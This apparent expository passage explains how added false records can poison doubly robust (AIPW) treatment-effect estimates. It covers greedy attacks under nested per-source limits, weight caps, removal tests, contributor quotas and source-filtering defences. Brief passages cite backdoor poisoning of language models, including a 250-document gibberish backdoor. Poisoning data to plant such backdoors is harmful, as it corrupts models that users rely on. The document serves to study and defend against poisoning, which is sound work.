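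Zhang, Lüdtke and Robitzsch (2026), in *A review and evaluation of doubly robust approaches*, describe two kinds of model that correct for such differences. An outcome model uses characteristics such as age and medical history to predict a patient's outcome with and without the treatment. A propensity model estimates the propensity score, the probability that a patient with those characteristics receives the treatment. The augmented inverse-probability-weighted estimator, or AIPW, combines the two. It gives each patient a score and reports the average:

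score = μ₁(X) − μ₀(X) + [A / e(X)] × (Y − μ₁(X)) − [(1 − A) / (1 − e(X))] × (Y − μ₀(X))

X is the patient's characteristics, Y is the outcome, and A is 1 if the patient was treated and 0 otherwise. The outcome model predicts μ₁(X) with treatment and μ₀(X) without it, and e(X) is the propensity score.

The difference μ₁(X) − μ₀(X) is the predicted effect of the drug on this patient. The next term applies only to treated patients and divides the residual (the actual outcome minus the predicted one) by the propensity score. The last term does the same for untreated patients, but divides by the probability of going untreated and has the opposite sign. If the outcome model's predictions are systematically wrong, the weighted residuals correct the average.

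### Why a rare patient counts so much

If only 2% of patients with certain characteristics take the drug, each one who takes it represents 50 such patients, so the estimator multiplies that patient's residual by 50.

Suppose the estimate from 1,000 patients is 0.5, and the outcome model predicts an effect of 0.5 for everyone. A corrupt hospital adds a treated patient with a propensity score of 0.02 and an outcome 2 below the prediction. The residual contributes −2/0.02 = −100, so the patient's score is 0.5 − 100 = −99.5. If the propensity score were 0.5, the same residual would contribute only −4.

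An untreated patient whose outcome is 2 above the prediction also contributes −100 if 98% of similar patients take the drug.

A weight of 50 is appropriate for a genuine treated patient, because on average 49 similar untreated patients arrive with each treated one. The attacker sends a treated patient without the 49 untreated ones.

Such a record need not look suspicious. Kim's attacker knows the whole analysis but must choose records from a catalogue that the analyst declared in advance. In most of the experiments, the catalogue contains four versions of each combination of characteristics in the real data, treated or untreated and with a low or high outcome. The low and high outcomes use the 1st and 99th percentiles of the honest residuals, so they are unusual but plausible. The attacker may normally use only one version of each patient.

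The results depend on this catalogue. A real attacker might do more damage by inventing combinations of characteristics that no honest patient has. Some catalogue entries might be medically impossible, which would make the attack look stronger than it is.

### From single records to a budget

A record's gain, d, is the distance between its score and the original estimate, counted as positive in the attacker's direction. The scores of the n original records add up to n times the original estimate. If the attacker adds q records and the analyst keeps using the old models, the new estimate is the total of all the scores divided by n + q. Subtracting the original estimate gives

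movement = (d₁ + d₂ + … + d_q) / (n + q)

In the example, five false patient records with a gain of 100 lower the estimate by 500/1,005, or 0.4975. The remaining effect is 0.0025, so these records almost erase the result from 1,000 real patients.

The denominator depends only on how many records the attacker adds, so the best attack of a given size uses the records with the largest gains. Kim proves that with nested capacities, the attacker can still find the best attack by choosing records from the largest gain down and skipping any that would exceed a limit. Adding another record increases the movement only if its gain is larger than the movement so far, so the strongest attack may use less than the full budget.

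The same formula gives the smallest budget that changes a decision. Let D be the movement needed to cross the decision threshold. If every added record has the same gain d, the attacker needs

q ≥ nD / (d − D)

The attacker needs 6 records to bring the estimate from 0.5 down to zero (D = 0.5). The table compares this case with two others. In the last row, the analyst has capped the weight 1/e(X) at 10.

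| Propensity score of added patients | Weight cap | Contribution of each residual | Movement from 5 records | Records needed to reach zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | None | −4 | 0.02 | 143 |
| 0.02 | None | −100 | 0.50 | 6 |
| 0.02 | 10 | −20 | 0.10 | 26 |

If an analyst cares more about statistical significance than about the estimate's sign, the estimate must move by the distance from zero to the nearer end of the confidence interval. Kim keeps the interval's width fixed in this calculation, although added records could also change it.

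### When the analyst refits the models

An analyst who receives new records will usually refit both models, which can weaken the attack considerably. Suppose 50 patients in the original data share the false patients' characteristics, only one of the 50 was treated, and the analyst fits the models separately for each such group. Adding the five false treated patients raises the estimated propensity score from 1/50 to 6/55, so the weight falls from 50 to about 9. If the genuine treated patient's outcome matched the old prediction, the new prediction for treated patients in this group is 1.67 lower, which also shrinks the false patients' residuals. The estimate falls by 0.09 instead of 0.50.

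However, most models don't treat each group separately. A false record changes coefficients that apply to everyone, so it can also change predictions for patients very different from the one it describes. So a record may still be useful to the attacker even if its own gain is small.

The attacker could refit both models for every candidate record to find the best ones. Kim offers a faster approximation called total influence, which uses the same idea as the influence functions for trained models:

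total influence = (score − original estimate) + aᵀH⁻¹U

The part in brackets is the record's direct effect. U measures how strongly the record pulls on the models' coefficients, H⁻¹ converts this pull into a change in the coefficients, and a measures how the estimate responds to that change. The sum of the total influences, divided by n + q, approximates how far the estimate moves after refitting. The attacker needs to solve only one system of equations to rank the whole catalogue.

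The approximation is very accurate for one added record. In 337 tests, its correlation with the result of a full refit was 0.999, and its typical error was 30% smaller than that of the formula with fixed models. It can be far off when many records are added. When the attacker added 2% more records to simulated data with very uneven propensity scores, the approximation gave a median movement of 8.80, while the refitted estimates had a typical error of 1.37.

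### Results in simulations

Kim simulated datasets of 1,500 patients with a true effect of 0.5. The attacker added 15 records, or 1%, chosen by total influence, and the analyst refitted both models. The simulations varied the overlap, or how similar the treated and untreated patients were. With poor overlap, many patients have a propensity score close to 0 or 1, so the attacker has more opportunities to add a record with a large weight.

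The table shows the median downward movement over 60 datasets for each combination.

| Models and records | Good overlap | Moderate overlap | Poor overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both models correct | 0.113 | 0.413 | 1.761 |
| Outcome model wrong | 0.168 | 0.578 | 2.477 |
| Propensity model wrong | 0.097 | 0.256 | 0.736 |
| Both correct, records added at random | 0.000 | −0.001 | 0.001 |

When overlap is poor and the models are correct, an attack of median strength would change an estimate from 0.5 to about −1.3. A test that added records at random would not have revealed the problem.

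Copying the single most damaging record was less effective in large numbers. With moderate overlap, copies equal to 0.5% of the data moved the estimate by 0.368, but copies equal to 5% moved it by only 0.247, because the refitted models adapted to them. The shift caused by an attack spread over different patients grew from 0.352 to 0.507 over the same range. At 5%, a check for duplicates would therefore have stopped only the weaker attack.

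With the models held fixed, the formula gave a movement of 2.248 at 5%, more than four times what the spread-out attack achieved after refitting. The formula is exact if the analyst keeps the old models, but it can greatly exaggerate the danger if the analyst refits them.

Similar attacks worked on ten benchmark datasets that combine real patient characteristics with simulated treatments and outcomes. Each had 4,802 records. Adding 1% more records moved the estimate by a median of 0.415, and adding 2% moved it by 0.647.

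### Sixteen records in a smoking study

Kim also ran a test on real data from 1,566 people in a long-running US health study. The treatment was giving up smoking, and the outcome was the change in weight over ten years. In the original estimate, giving up smoking led to 3.40 kg more weight gain, with a standard error of 0.44 kg.

| Added records | Largest downward movement found | Largest upward movement found |
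|---|---|---|
| 0.5% (about 8) | 0.86 kg | 0.95 kg |
| 1% (16) | 1.34 kg | 1.48 kg |
| 2% (about 31) | 2.02 kg | 2.22 kg |

Sixteen records could therefore produce an estimate anywhere from about 2.1 to 4.9 kg. Even eight chosen records could add an error of 0.86 kg, which is the distance from the original estimate to either end of its 95% confidence interval. That interval describes only the uncertainty from random sampling.

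The conclusion that people gain weight when they quit smoking was harder to change. The lower end of the confidence interval was about 2.5 kg, and it would stay above zero under the 2% attack if the interval's width did not change. Even a 5% attack, about 78 records, reduced the estimate to 0.04 kg but did not reverse its sign. The direction of an estimated effect can thus be reliable even when its size is easy to manipulate.

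Stronger attacks may exist, because choosing records by total influence does not always give the best set once the models are refitted. These results also are not evidence about whether anyone tampered with the original study.

### What a weight cap costs

A cap limits the damage from rare patients by replacing any larger weight with a fixed maximum. With poor overlap and a 2% attack, tighter caps greatly reduced the typical error of the estimate:

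| Weight cap | Typical error after the attack |
|---|---|
| None | 1.369 |
| 20 | 0.576 |
| 10 | 0.390 |
| 5 | 0.266 |
| 3 | 0.225 |

In this simulation, the cap of 3 reduced the error even without an attack, from 0.070 to 0.062. But both models were correct, which is the easiest case for a cap. If the outcome model is wrong, the estimator needs the large weights to correct its errors, and a cap weakens that correction.

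*Impact of Near-Positivity Violations on IPTW-Estimated Marginal Structural Survival Models*, a simulation study of survival estimates, found a similar trade-off. Limiting extreme weights made estimates steadier but biased them, because the patients with those weights often provided the only data on what happens in a rare situation. Zhang, Lüdtke and Robitzsch point out that a larger sample reduces random variation but does not remove this bias. A cap reduces the influence of an honest hospital that treats unusual patients as well as the attacker's.

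In the smoking study, a cap of 5 barely changed the original estimate, from 3.40 to 3.42 kg. With the cap, 16 added records still moved the estimate down by 1.12 kg or up by 1.21 kg, only about a sixth less than without it. The cap helped much more in the simulation because overlap was much poorer there. A study with few extreme weights has less to gain.

### A guarantee that is too loose to use

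Total influence can suggest an attack, but it can't show that no stronger one exists. For capped weights, Kim proves an upper bound on the movement after refitting:

movement ≤ largest movement with fixed models + [q / (n + q)] × L × U_max / λ

U_max is the strongest pull that any record in the catalogue has on the models' coefficients. λ measures how strongly the fitting procedure resists changes to the coefficients, so dividing U_max by λ gives a limit on how far they can move. L is the most that any patient's score can change per unit of movement in the coefficients.

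The bound is a certificate only if the analyst keeps the cap and the data preparation fixed, and the fitting problem has a single, stable solution whatever records the attacker chooses. Kim meets the last condition with simple models and a penalty on large coefficients. The proof doesn't cover flexible machine-learning models.

The bound held in all 750 tests, but even in the most favourable setting its median ratio to the actual movement was about 10,900. If an attack moved an estimate by 0.2, a bound that loose would allow a movement of more than 2,000, which is useless for a decision about an effect of 0.5. The bound is so loose partly because the formula multiplies several worst cases that need not occur together, and partly because the penalty in the simulations was only 0.01. An analyst who relies on the penalty alone to guarantee λ has to divide by 0.01, which multiplies the result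 by 100.

Kim had intended the bound to help analysts choose the weakest cap that guarantees a stable decision. Given these results, Kim instead recommends comparing caps by total influence. A measure based on total influence ranked 18 combinations of overlap and cap almost in the order of their actual errors under attack.

*Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) describes a related method for trained models. It follows a training run step by step and calculates a range containing all the parameters the model could end up with under any permitted changes to the data. Researchers can then check whether any model within that range would give a different prediction. These ranges can also be wider than necessary, so a failed check doesn't prove that an attack could change the prediction. Kim suggests that such methods might produce a tighter bound for treatment effects.

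### Why double robustness doesn't help

Statisticians call AIPW "doubly robust" because, given enough unpoisoned data, its estimate approaches the true effect if either the outcome model or the propensity model is correct. This robustness covers only mistakes in the analyst's models, so it doesn't protect against poisoning.

If the outcome model is correct, the residuals of honest patients average zero for every combination of characteristics, so even large weights don't bias the estimate. But an attacker can send only patients with a residual of −2. If the propensity model is correct, 2% of honest patients with a score of 0.02 are treated, so giving each treated patient a weight of 50 represents the group properly. But the attacker's patients are all treated. The same attack therefore breaks both conditions, even when both models are perfectly correct for honest patients.

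The simulations are consistent with this, since the attack worked when both models were correct and when either was wrong. It worked less well when the propensity model was wrong, probably because that model missed part of what determined treatment and gave fewer patients a score close to 0 or 1. That would have made the largest weights smaller, much as a cap does.

Doubly robust methods have limits even without an attacker. In *Demystifying Double Robustness*, Kang and Schafer (2008) simulated missing outcomes when both models were slightly wrong but looked trustworthy. None of the doubly robust methods they tried did better than predicting the missing outcomes with a regression, and methods that used inverse weights were sensitive to errors when some propensity scores were small. Zhang, Lüdtke and Robitzsch found more benefit from doubly robust methods in their simulations, particularly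 from a version that uses the weights to fit the outcome model. Neither study included an attacker, but small propensity scores cause trouble with or without one.

### One number instead of a model's behaviour

An attacker who targets a treatment effect does harm as soon as the analysts publish the wrong number. Unlike someone who plants a backdoor, this attacker doesn't have to get a trigger into an input later.

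The estimate is also harder to test than an image classifier. The hospitals don't know any patient's outcome both with and without the drug, so they have no known answers to check the estimate against. A randomised trial might provide a comparison, but researchers often use pooled records because they have no suitable trial.

The attacker's calculation can be much easier than the two-level problem of poisoning a trained model. When the models are fixed, finding the best attack on AIPW only requires sorting a list of gains. Refitting the models makes the problem two-level again, but it stays small because the models have few coefficients and the attacker can refit them quickly.

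More honest data protect better against this attack than against a simple backdoor. In the AIPW example, the number of false records the attacker needs grows in proportion to n. With a million honest patients instead of 1,000, the attacker would need 5,026 of the same false records instead of 6. However, a larger dataset may also contain rarer kinds of patient, which would give the attacker records with even larger weights to copy.

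Earlier researchers had attacked causal analyses by manipulating the assignment of treatments in randomised trials, choosing which values would be missing from a dataset, or poisoning data used to evaluate a policy before trying it. Kim's contribution is to combine added records with limits on each source and to give an exact answer for fixed models.

### Tests that remove records instead

Economists have a related test that measures how much a result changes when a few existing records are removed. Broderick, Giordano and Meager (2020) developed it in *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric* for ordinary research, where surveyors may fail to find some people or lose their answers. Trying every possible removal is usually impossible. With 400 records, there are more than a billion ways to remove four, and testing them all at one second each would take over 33 years.

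The method gives each record a weight of 1 and estimates how much the result would change if that weight were slightly reduced. It then removes the records with the largest estimated effect and repeats the original analysis without them. The method may miss the set of records whose removal would change the result most, but the repeated analysis proves that at least the observed change is possible.

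In a Mexican study of small loans, one record out of 16,500 determined whether the estimated effect on household profit was positive or negative. In a study of public health insurance in Oregon, removing less than 1% of the data could reverse the sign of some health effects. Other results held even when 5% or 10% of the data was removed. A small standard error did not guarantee stability, because standard errors shrink as the sample grows, but sensitivity to removing a fixed share of the data does not.

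Analysts can now find the worst set exactly for some estimates. In *Finding Most Influential Sets*, Konrad and Kuschnig (2026) consider estimates that are one sum divided by another, such as the slope of a regression line. Removing a record changes both sums, so its effect depends on which other records are gone. In one of their five-point examples, the single most influential point isn't in the most influential set of three, so a method that removes that point first and never puts it back can't find that set. Kim's problem doesn't have this difficulty when the models are fixed, because the denominator is always n + q.

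Konrad and Kuschnig solve the harder problem by guessing the largest possible change, choosing the best records for that guess, and using the result as the next guess. In their main tests, the method took at most six rounds, even with a million records. They applied it to seven trials of small loans, each with at least 961 records. Removing one record reversed the sign of the average effect in two trials, and removing 15 was enough in all seven.

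In *Stress-Testing Causal Claims via Cardinality Repairs*, Gabbay, Guan and colleagues (2025) choose a target range for an estimated effect, then look for the smallest set of records whose removal brings the estimate into that range. In data on twins, the heavier twin was 1.6 percentage points less likely to die in the first year. Removing 270 records, or 1.1% of the data, reduced this difference to 0.09 points. Common checks would not have flagged those records as outliers.

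These tests need no list of false records, because they use only the data the analyst already has. For the same reason, they can miss an attack that adds records. Suppose blood pressure fell by exactly 8 mmHg in all 1,000 patients in the ten clinics. Removing any of them would leave the average at 8, so the result would look stable, but adding 20 invented patients with a fall of 40 would still raise the average by 0.63.

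## What do limits on each source's contribution achieve?

In the ten-clinic example, with a cap of 20 extra records per clinic, one corrupt clinic could move the result by at most 0.63 mmHg, no matter how many patients it invented. A real network may have several limits at once, such as one version of each patient's record, a few records from each clinician and a few dozen from each hospital. An attacker who knows these limits will look for the most damaging records that fit within all of them. An analyst has to find those records too in order to measure how much protection the limits provide.

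### Limits inside limits

Kim sorts the candidate records into four levels. Alternative versions of one patient form a profile, profiles belong to a contributor, contributors to a site, and sites to a network. Every group L at every level has a capacity c_L. The attacker may add a set of records I only if, for each group,

number of records in I that belong to L ≤ c_L

When a nurse enters a false patient at a hospital, the record counts once toward each of four limits: those for the patient's profile, the nurse, the hospital and the network.

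Mathematicians call a collection of such nested groups, which never partly overlap, a laminar family. *Laminar Matroids* (2016) studies the structures that these families and their capacities define.

Kim advises analysts to set the catalogue and the capacities before they see which records rank highest. An analyst who set the limits afterwards could choose ones that exclude the worst records.

### Finding the strongest attack

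As long as the analyst keeps the old models, the attacker can find the best records by going through the candidates once, from largest gain to smallest, and skipping any that would break a limit.

Suppose the study has n = 97 records and the limits are one new record per profile, two per site and three overall. To keep the example small, it has no contributor level.

| Gain | Where the record belongs | Decision |
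|---|---|---|
| 50 | Site A, profile 1 | Accept |
| 45 | Site A, profile 1 | Skip, because profile 1 is full |
| 40 | Site A, profile 2 | Accept |
| 35 | Site A, profile 3 | Skip, because site A is full |
| 20 | Site B, profile 4 | Accept |
| 10 | Site B, profile 5 | Skip, because the overall limit is reached |

The three accepted records move the estimate by (50 + 40 + 20)/(97 + 3) = 1.10. If only the overall limit applied, the attacker would take 50, 45 and 40 and move the estimate by 1.35. The profile limit alone would reduce this to 1.25, and the site limit reduces it further to 1.10.

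Suppose the study's conclusion changes if the estimate moves by 0.95. With only the overall limit, two records are enough, since 95/99 is 0.96. With all the limits, the best two records move the estimate by 90/99, or 0.91, so the attacker needs three. The profile limit causes this difference, because the site limit has no effect until the third record.

The site limit matters more if the attacker controls only site A. The attacker is then limited to two records and a movement of 0.91, which is not enough to change the conclusion. Without the profile and site limits, the attacker could achieve the full 1.35 from site A alone.

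### Why no other choice does better

Taking the best available record each time is a greedy method. Greedy methods often fail because an early choice blocks better ones later, but Kim proves that this cannot happen with nested groups. The proof takes any other set of the same size and swaps its records for the scan's, one at a time, without ever lowering the total gain.

Let the rival be an allowed set of k records with the largest possible total gain. Let e be the first of the scan's first k picks that the rival lacks, so the rival contains every pick before e. The aim is to add e to the rival and remove another record, j, that isn't one of those earlier picks.

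If adding e to the rival would break no group's limit, any such j will do. Otherwise, at least one group containing e is full in the rival. All groups containing e share that record, so each must lie inside the next, as a site lies inside a network. The smallest full group still had room for e after the scan's earlier picks, but it has no room in the rival. The rival must therefore include a record from that group that the scan had not picked, and this record can serve as j.

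The exchange doesn't change the number of records in that group or in any larger group that contains it. A smaller group that contains e may gain a record, but it had room for one because the chosen group was the smallest full one. The new set is therefore within all the limits.

The exchange also can't reduce the total gain. If j had a larger gain than e, the scan would have reached j first. It would also have accepted j, since the rival contains j and all the scan's earlier picks without breaking a limit. But the scan had not picked j, so j's gain is at most e's. Repeating the exchange for each missing pick turns the rival into the scan's set without reducing the total gain.

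In the example, suppose the rival consists of the records with gains of 50, 35 and 20, which total 105. The scan's first pick that the rival lacks is the 40. Site A is the smallest full group that contains this record, so the attacker replaces the 35, also from site A, with the 40, and the total rises to 110. Replacing the 20 instead would leave three records from site A, which the limits forbid.

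The argument works for every k, so the best set of three contains the best set of two, and a single pass through the list gives the strongest attack of every size. With J candidates that each belong to at most H groups, sorting takes about J log J steps and checking the limits takes at most J × H. Kim compared the scan with an exhaustive search of two small catalogues and found no difference.

### Why the attacker may stop early

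A record whose gain is smaller than the movement so far would weaken the attack. If site B's best record had a gain of 0.5 instead of 20, accepting it would reduce the movement from 90/99 = 0.909 to 90.5/100 = 0.905, so the attacker would do better to leave the third place empty.

The gains shrink as the scan goes on, so no later record can help either. Limits can make the attacker stop sooner. In the altered example, adding site A's 35 would help the attacker, but the site limit rules it out, and the remaining records are too weak to be worth adding.

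### When groups overlap

The scan can fail if two groups share some records but neither contains the other. Suppose a nurse enters record a at one hospital and record b at another, and a colleague enters record c at the first hospital. The network allows one new record from the nurse's group, {a, b}, and one from the first hospital's group, {a, c}.

Suppose the gains are 3 for record a and 2 each for records b and c. The scan accepts a, which fills both groups, and stops with a total of 3. But b and c are in different groups, so the attacker could have added both instead of a, for a total of 4.

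The exchange argument fails because adding a requires removing both b and c. *The Simulated Greedy Algorithm for Several Submodular Matroid Secretary Problems* (2011) states that, under nested capacities, if one allowed set is smaller than another, some record from the larger set can always join the smaller one. Here {a} is smaller than {b, c}, but neither b nor c can join it.

This error is dangerous for an analyst testing a study, because the scan would report a weaker attack than the strongest one possible. One remedy is to treat the nurse as two contributors, one at each hospital. The groups are then nested, and the scan accepts a and b for a total of 5. That total is more than any real attack could achieve, because it allows the nurse one record at each hospital, but it doesn't understate the danger. Time limits can cause the same problem. A monthly limit on the whole network overlaps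 with each site's yearly limit, since each covers some records that the other doesn't.

Privacy researchers face a similar problem when they cap how many records each person contributes to achieve differential privacy, a guarantee that one person's data can have only a small effect on the output. *Scalable contribution bounding to achieve privacy* (2025) points out that a photograph of several people or a shared document belongs to more than one user, so users' sets of records overlap. *It's My Data Too* (Ganesh, McKenna and colleagues, 2025) shows that finding the largest set of records within such caps is NP-hard, meaning no known method solves every large case quickly. The problem remains NP-hard even if each user may contribute only one record and each record belongs to at most three users.

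Real overlaps may cause less trouble. Ganesh and colleagues tested a greedy method on research papers, each of which belongs to all its authors. With caps of two and three papers per author, the method kept about 98.7% as many papers as the best possible selection. Their exact solver did not finish for any higher cap. The test counted every paper equally, but an attacker's records can have very different gains, so the greedy method might do worse at finding the strongest attack.

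### Forty simulated networks

Kim simulated 40 networks of eight sites each to measure what each level of limits adds. Each site had 20 contributors with ten records each, for 1,600 records per network. The rare patients whose records get large weights were concentrated at some sites. The attacker's 5% budget allowed 80 added records, or 32 when a limit on the whole network reduced the number.

The search for a strong attack might work less well under some limits than others, which would make policies with those limits look safer than they are. Kim therefore tried the attacks found under all four policies and, for each policy, kept the strongest one it allowed. The table gives medians.

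| Limits | Movement with fixed models | Movement after refitting | Largest site's share of added records | Most records from one contributor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One per profile | 4.47 | 0.605 | 36.9% | 5 |
| Also 32 in the network | 2.62 | 0.578 | 20.3% | 3 |
| Also four per site | 1.84 | 0.558 | 12.5% | 3 |
| Also one per contributor | 1.79 | 0.552 | 12.5% | 1 |

With the models held fixed, the full set of limits cut the movement by 60%, partly because there were 32 records instead of 80. After refitting, the limits cut the movement by only 8.8%. Losing 48 of the 80 records reduced it by less than 5%.

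The limits probably look weak because they exclude many of the records with the largest gains, and refitting had already removed much of those records' effect. False records can also shift coefficients that apply to patients at every site, and a site limit doesn't prevent this if the attacker can send enough records through other sites.

The attacker in this simulation could use all eight sites, which is the hardest case for a site limit. Under the last policy, the full attack needs 32 contributors spread over every site. The largest site's share falls to 12.5% because the rules limit each site to four of the 32 records.

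A site limit should help most against an attacker who controls a single site. Each site has 200 profiles, so with only the profile limit, a corrupt site could send all 80 records itself. With the site limit, it could send only four, or 0.25% of the original data. Kim did not simulate this attacker, so the 8.8% doesn't measure how much such limits help in general.

### Copies and spread-out attacks

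A limit of one record per profile also stops the attacker from sending many copies of the most damaging record. Copying would be the best attack if the models were fixed, but refitting them makes large numbers of copies less effective. In the earlier simulation with moderate overlap, copies at a 2% budget moved the refitted estimate by 0.277, while records spread over different profiles moved it by 0.452. In the benchmark with real patient characteristics, the same budget moved it by 0.242 with copies and 0.647 with spread-out records.

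This is because each additional copy has less left to change. Suppose a study of 1,000 patients contains five groups of 50, each with only one patient who took the drug. The analyst fits the models separately for each group, and the attacker can add five false patients recorded as treated, each with an outcome 2 below the old prediction.

If all five false patients go into one group, the estimate falls by 0.09, as in the earlier example of refitting. The first alone would have lowered it by 0.05, so the other four together add only 0.04. However many copies are added, the group's predicted outcome with treatment can't fall by more than 2.

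If the attacker puts one false patient into each of the five groups, each prediction falls by 1, halfway to the false outcome. That affects 5 × 51 = 255 patients, and the estimate falls by 255/1,005 = 0.25. With fixed models, the two attacks would be equally strong.

A profile limit doesn't help a skilled attacker, who could have spread the records anyway. It only removes options, so it can't make the best possible attack stronger. But it can push a careless attacker from a weak attack to a stronger one by forcing them to spread the records, and an analyst who tests a study only with repeated records will underestimate the danger. Similarly, in language-model experiments by Souly and colleagues, a backdoor needed more poisoned examples when they were concentrated in the same training batches.

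### Honest data lost to quotas

Kim's capacities count only the attacker's records. A network usually can't tell which records those are, so its quota applies to honest records too. In the simulated networks, a quota of four new records per site would let a site with 200 patients add only four more. That would restrict the attacker but also nearly stop the study from growing. If sites compete for a shared total of 32 places with no individual limits, a corrupt site could fill them all, leaving none for the others.

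Capping each source's contribution can discard most of the data when records have several owners. Ganesh and colleagues began with 1.9 million papers. A cap of two papers per author left 370,019 (about a fifth), and a cap of three left 475,831 (about a quarter). These caps are tight because they are meant to protect privacy, and a quota against poisoning could be looser.

The remaining papers were also not typical. The greedy method tends to select papers with few authors, because a paper with many authors uses up many people's allowances. A model trained on this selection did noticeably worse than one trained on a random selection of the same size. Papers with more authors, which the cap tended to exclude, turned out to be at least as useful for training as the average paper.

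*Click Without Compromise* (2024), a paper on measuring online advertising, sets each day's cap based on how many records people contribute. With a cap at the 95th percentile, for example, 95% of people lose no records. However, a few heavy contributors may supply much of the data, and *Practical Considerations for Differential Privacy* (2024) warns that the records a cap removes may include the most unusual or interesting cases.

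### Large sites

Applying the same quota to every site gives large sites less weight than their share of patients. Suppose a city hospital reports 1,100 patients whose blood pressure fell by an average of 6 mmHg, and nine clinics report 100 patients each with an average fall of 8 mmHg. The average fall across all 2,000 patients is 6.9 mmHg. If the network accepts only 100 records per site, the average rises to 7.8 mmHg, even though no one has attacked the data.

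The analyst could correct this by counting each of the hospital's remaining records 11 times, but that would also restore the hospital's influence. If the hospital is corrupt and reports a fall of 40 for all 100 of its patients, the average rises to 11.2 without the correction and to 25.6 with it. The network has to decide whether misrepresenting the hospital's patients is a greater risk than trusting the hospital too much.

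The same choice arises in federated learning, where weighting each participant by its amount of data can make training much faster, according to Portnoy, Tirosh and Hendler (2020) in *Towards Federated Learning With Byzantine-Robust Client Weighting*. Capping large participants loses some of that speed. *A Huber Loss Minimization Approach to Byzantine Robust Federated Learning* (2023) instead keeps large participants and judges their updates more strictly. An honest participant with a lot of data should send an update close to most of the others, so an unusual update is more suspicious from a large participant than from a small one. This method still requires that attackers make up only a small share of the participants and hold only a small share of the data.

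### False identities

Limiting each source's contribution works only if an attacker can't easily act as several sources. Gmail's spam filter learns partly from users' reports. In *Attacks against machine learning*, Bursztein (2018) describes at least four large attempts within a few months to mislead the filter by reporting huge amounts of spam as legitimate. He recommends limiting how many examples each user can contribute, or giving each further example less weight. But he also says that websites' limits on accounts and internet addresses are a major reason that black markets for both exist.

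Nested limits help when identities are harder to fake at one level than at another. A dishonest hospital could register 50 clinicians who don't exist, and a limit of one record per clinician would then allow 50 false records. A limit of four records for the whole hospital would still allow only four, and a hospital is much harder to invent than a clinician. The network should therefore set its tightest limits at a level where it can check who the members are.

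Such checks require the hospital network to know who sent each record. *Practical Considerations for Differential Privacy* notes that to enforce caps correctly, an organisation has to keep identifying information that it might otherwise delete. The network would need to keep the clinician's identity with every record, and have a way to recognise the same patient in different submissions.

On the open web, there may be no level, whether domain or owner, at which identities are hard to fake. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov suggest that engineers set a quota for each contributor if they find that their model learns backdoors from too little poisoned data. For the gibberish backdoor that needed 250 documents, a quota of ten documents per domain would force the attacker to use 25 domains. An attacker could get that many by buying expired domains, and a limit on each owner would help only if the developer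 could find out who owns the domains.

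## Can a learner resist poisoning if it knows which source sent each record?

Quotas restrict honest and corrupt sources alike. A learner that knows where each record came from can also compare the sources and leave out those that disagree with the rest. Konstantinov and colleagues proved that this approach can bring a learner as close as it likes to the best achievable error if fewer than half of the sources are corrupt, the honest ones all sample from the same population, and each source sends enough records. No amount of data makes this possible in a single dataset with a fixed fraction of bad records.

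### One bad contributor in ten

Suppose ten contributors each send 1,000 animal photographs, and one contributor is corrupt. An unusual dog that could pass for a fox appears in one in 18 genuine photographs, so each honest contributor sends about 56 photographs of it, and the nine together send about 500. The corrupt contributor sends 500 photographs of the dog labelled "fox" and 500 ordinary photographs with correct labels.

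If the company merges all the data, it faces the same tie as in the single-dataset example, with 500 votes for each label. If it guesses wrong, it misclassifies 5.6% of genuine photographs. Konstantinov and colleagues use this construction to prove an error floor of order α/(1 − α) for learners that merge the data first.

With the contributor labels, the company sees nine contributors who call the animal a dog and one who calls it a fox.

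### How the filter works

To turn this comparison into a general method, the learner needs a measure of how much two sources disagree. Konstantinov and colleagues use the discrepancy. For a given classification rule h, let errᵢ(h) be the share of source i's records that the rule gets wrong. The discrepancy between sources i and j is the largest gap that any available rule produces:

discrepancy(i, j) = max over h of |errᵢ(h) − errⱼ(h)|

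The learner then proceeds as follows:

1. Compute the discrepancy between every two sources.
2. Keep each source whose discrepancy is below a threshold for at least half of the other sources.
3. Merge the sources that remain and train on them as usual.

In the example, a rule that labels the animal a dog makes no mistakes on the honest contributors' photographs but gets half of the corrupt contributor's wrong, so the discrepancy is at least 50 percentage points. Honest contributors differ from one another only by chance, so with a threshold of 5 points, the filter keeps all nine honest contributors and drops the corrupt one.

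The attacker could try to stay under the threshold by sending the usual 56 photographs of the animal and changing only 50 of the labels to "fox". The filter would accept the source, but the merged data would contain about 506 "dog" labels and 50 "fox" labels, so the learner would still classify the animal correctly.

The general proof works the same way. Let every rule's error on every honest source be within s of the rule's true error, where s shrinks roughly as 1/√r and r is the number of records per source. A rule's errors on two honest sources then differ by at most 2s, so the learner uses 2s as the threshold. Honest sources are in the majority, so each is within 2s of enough others to pass.

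A corrupt source can also pass, but only if it is close to at least one honest source, because there are too few corrupt sources to pass by being close only to each other. Any rule's error on the corrupt source's data is then within 2s of its error on that honest source's data, and within 3s of its true error. Corrupt sources make up at most a fraction α of the total, so they shift any rule's measured error by at most 3αs. They can make the best rule look worse by that amount and another rule look better by the same amount, so the chosen rule's error can exceed the best rule's by up to 6αs, plus the ordinary sampling error from the honest data.

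The learner doesn't need to know α. If every source is honest, the filter keeps them all and the learner loses nothing. Computing the discrepancy is harder because it requires searching over every rule the model could learn. Konstantinov and colleagues don't analyze computing time, and an exact search would be impractical for a large neural network.

### How quickly the error falls

For many common types of model, the error above the best achievable is of order

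1/√((N − k)r) + α/√r

where k of the N sources are corrupt. The first term is the sampling error from all the honest records together, and the second is the attacker's contribution. For ten sources with 1,000 records each, one of them corrupt, the formula gives 0.0105 + 0.0032, or about 0.014. A learner with a single clean source of 1,000 records would have 1/√1,000, or about 0.032. These figures leave out constants and logarithms, so they are useful for comparison but are not predicted error rates.

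| Sources (N) | Corrupt sources (k) | Records per source (r) | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1,000 | 0.032 |
| 10 | 0 | 1,000 | 0.010 |
| 10 | 1 | 1,000 | 0.014 |
| 10 | 4 | 1,000 | 0.026 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 1,000 | 0.0042 |
| 10 | 1 | 100,000 | 0.0014 |

An honest hospital can therefore do better by sharing data than by working alone, even if one of its partners is dishonest.

With 1,000 records per source and 95% confidence, Konstantinov and colleagues' upper bound on extra error, including its constants, is at least 0.20 for ten sources with one corrupt and at least 0.26 for one clean source. Sharing gives the better guarantee, but neither guarantee is much use to a hospital with so few records. At 100,000 records per source, the figures fall to 0.020 and 0.026.

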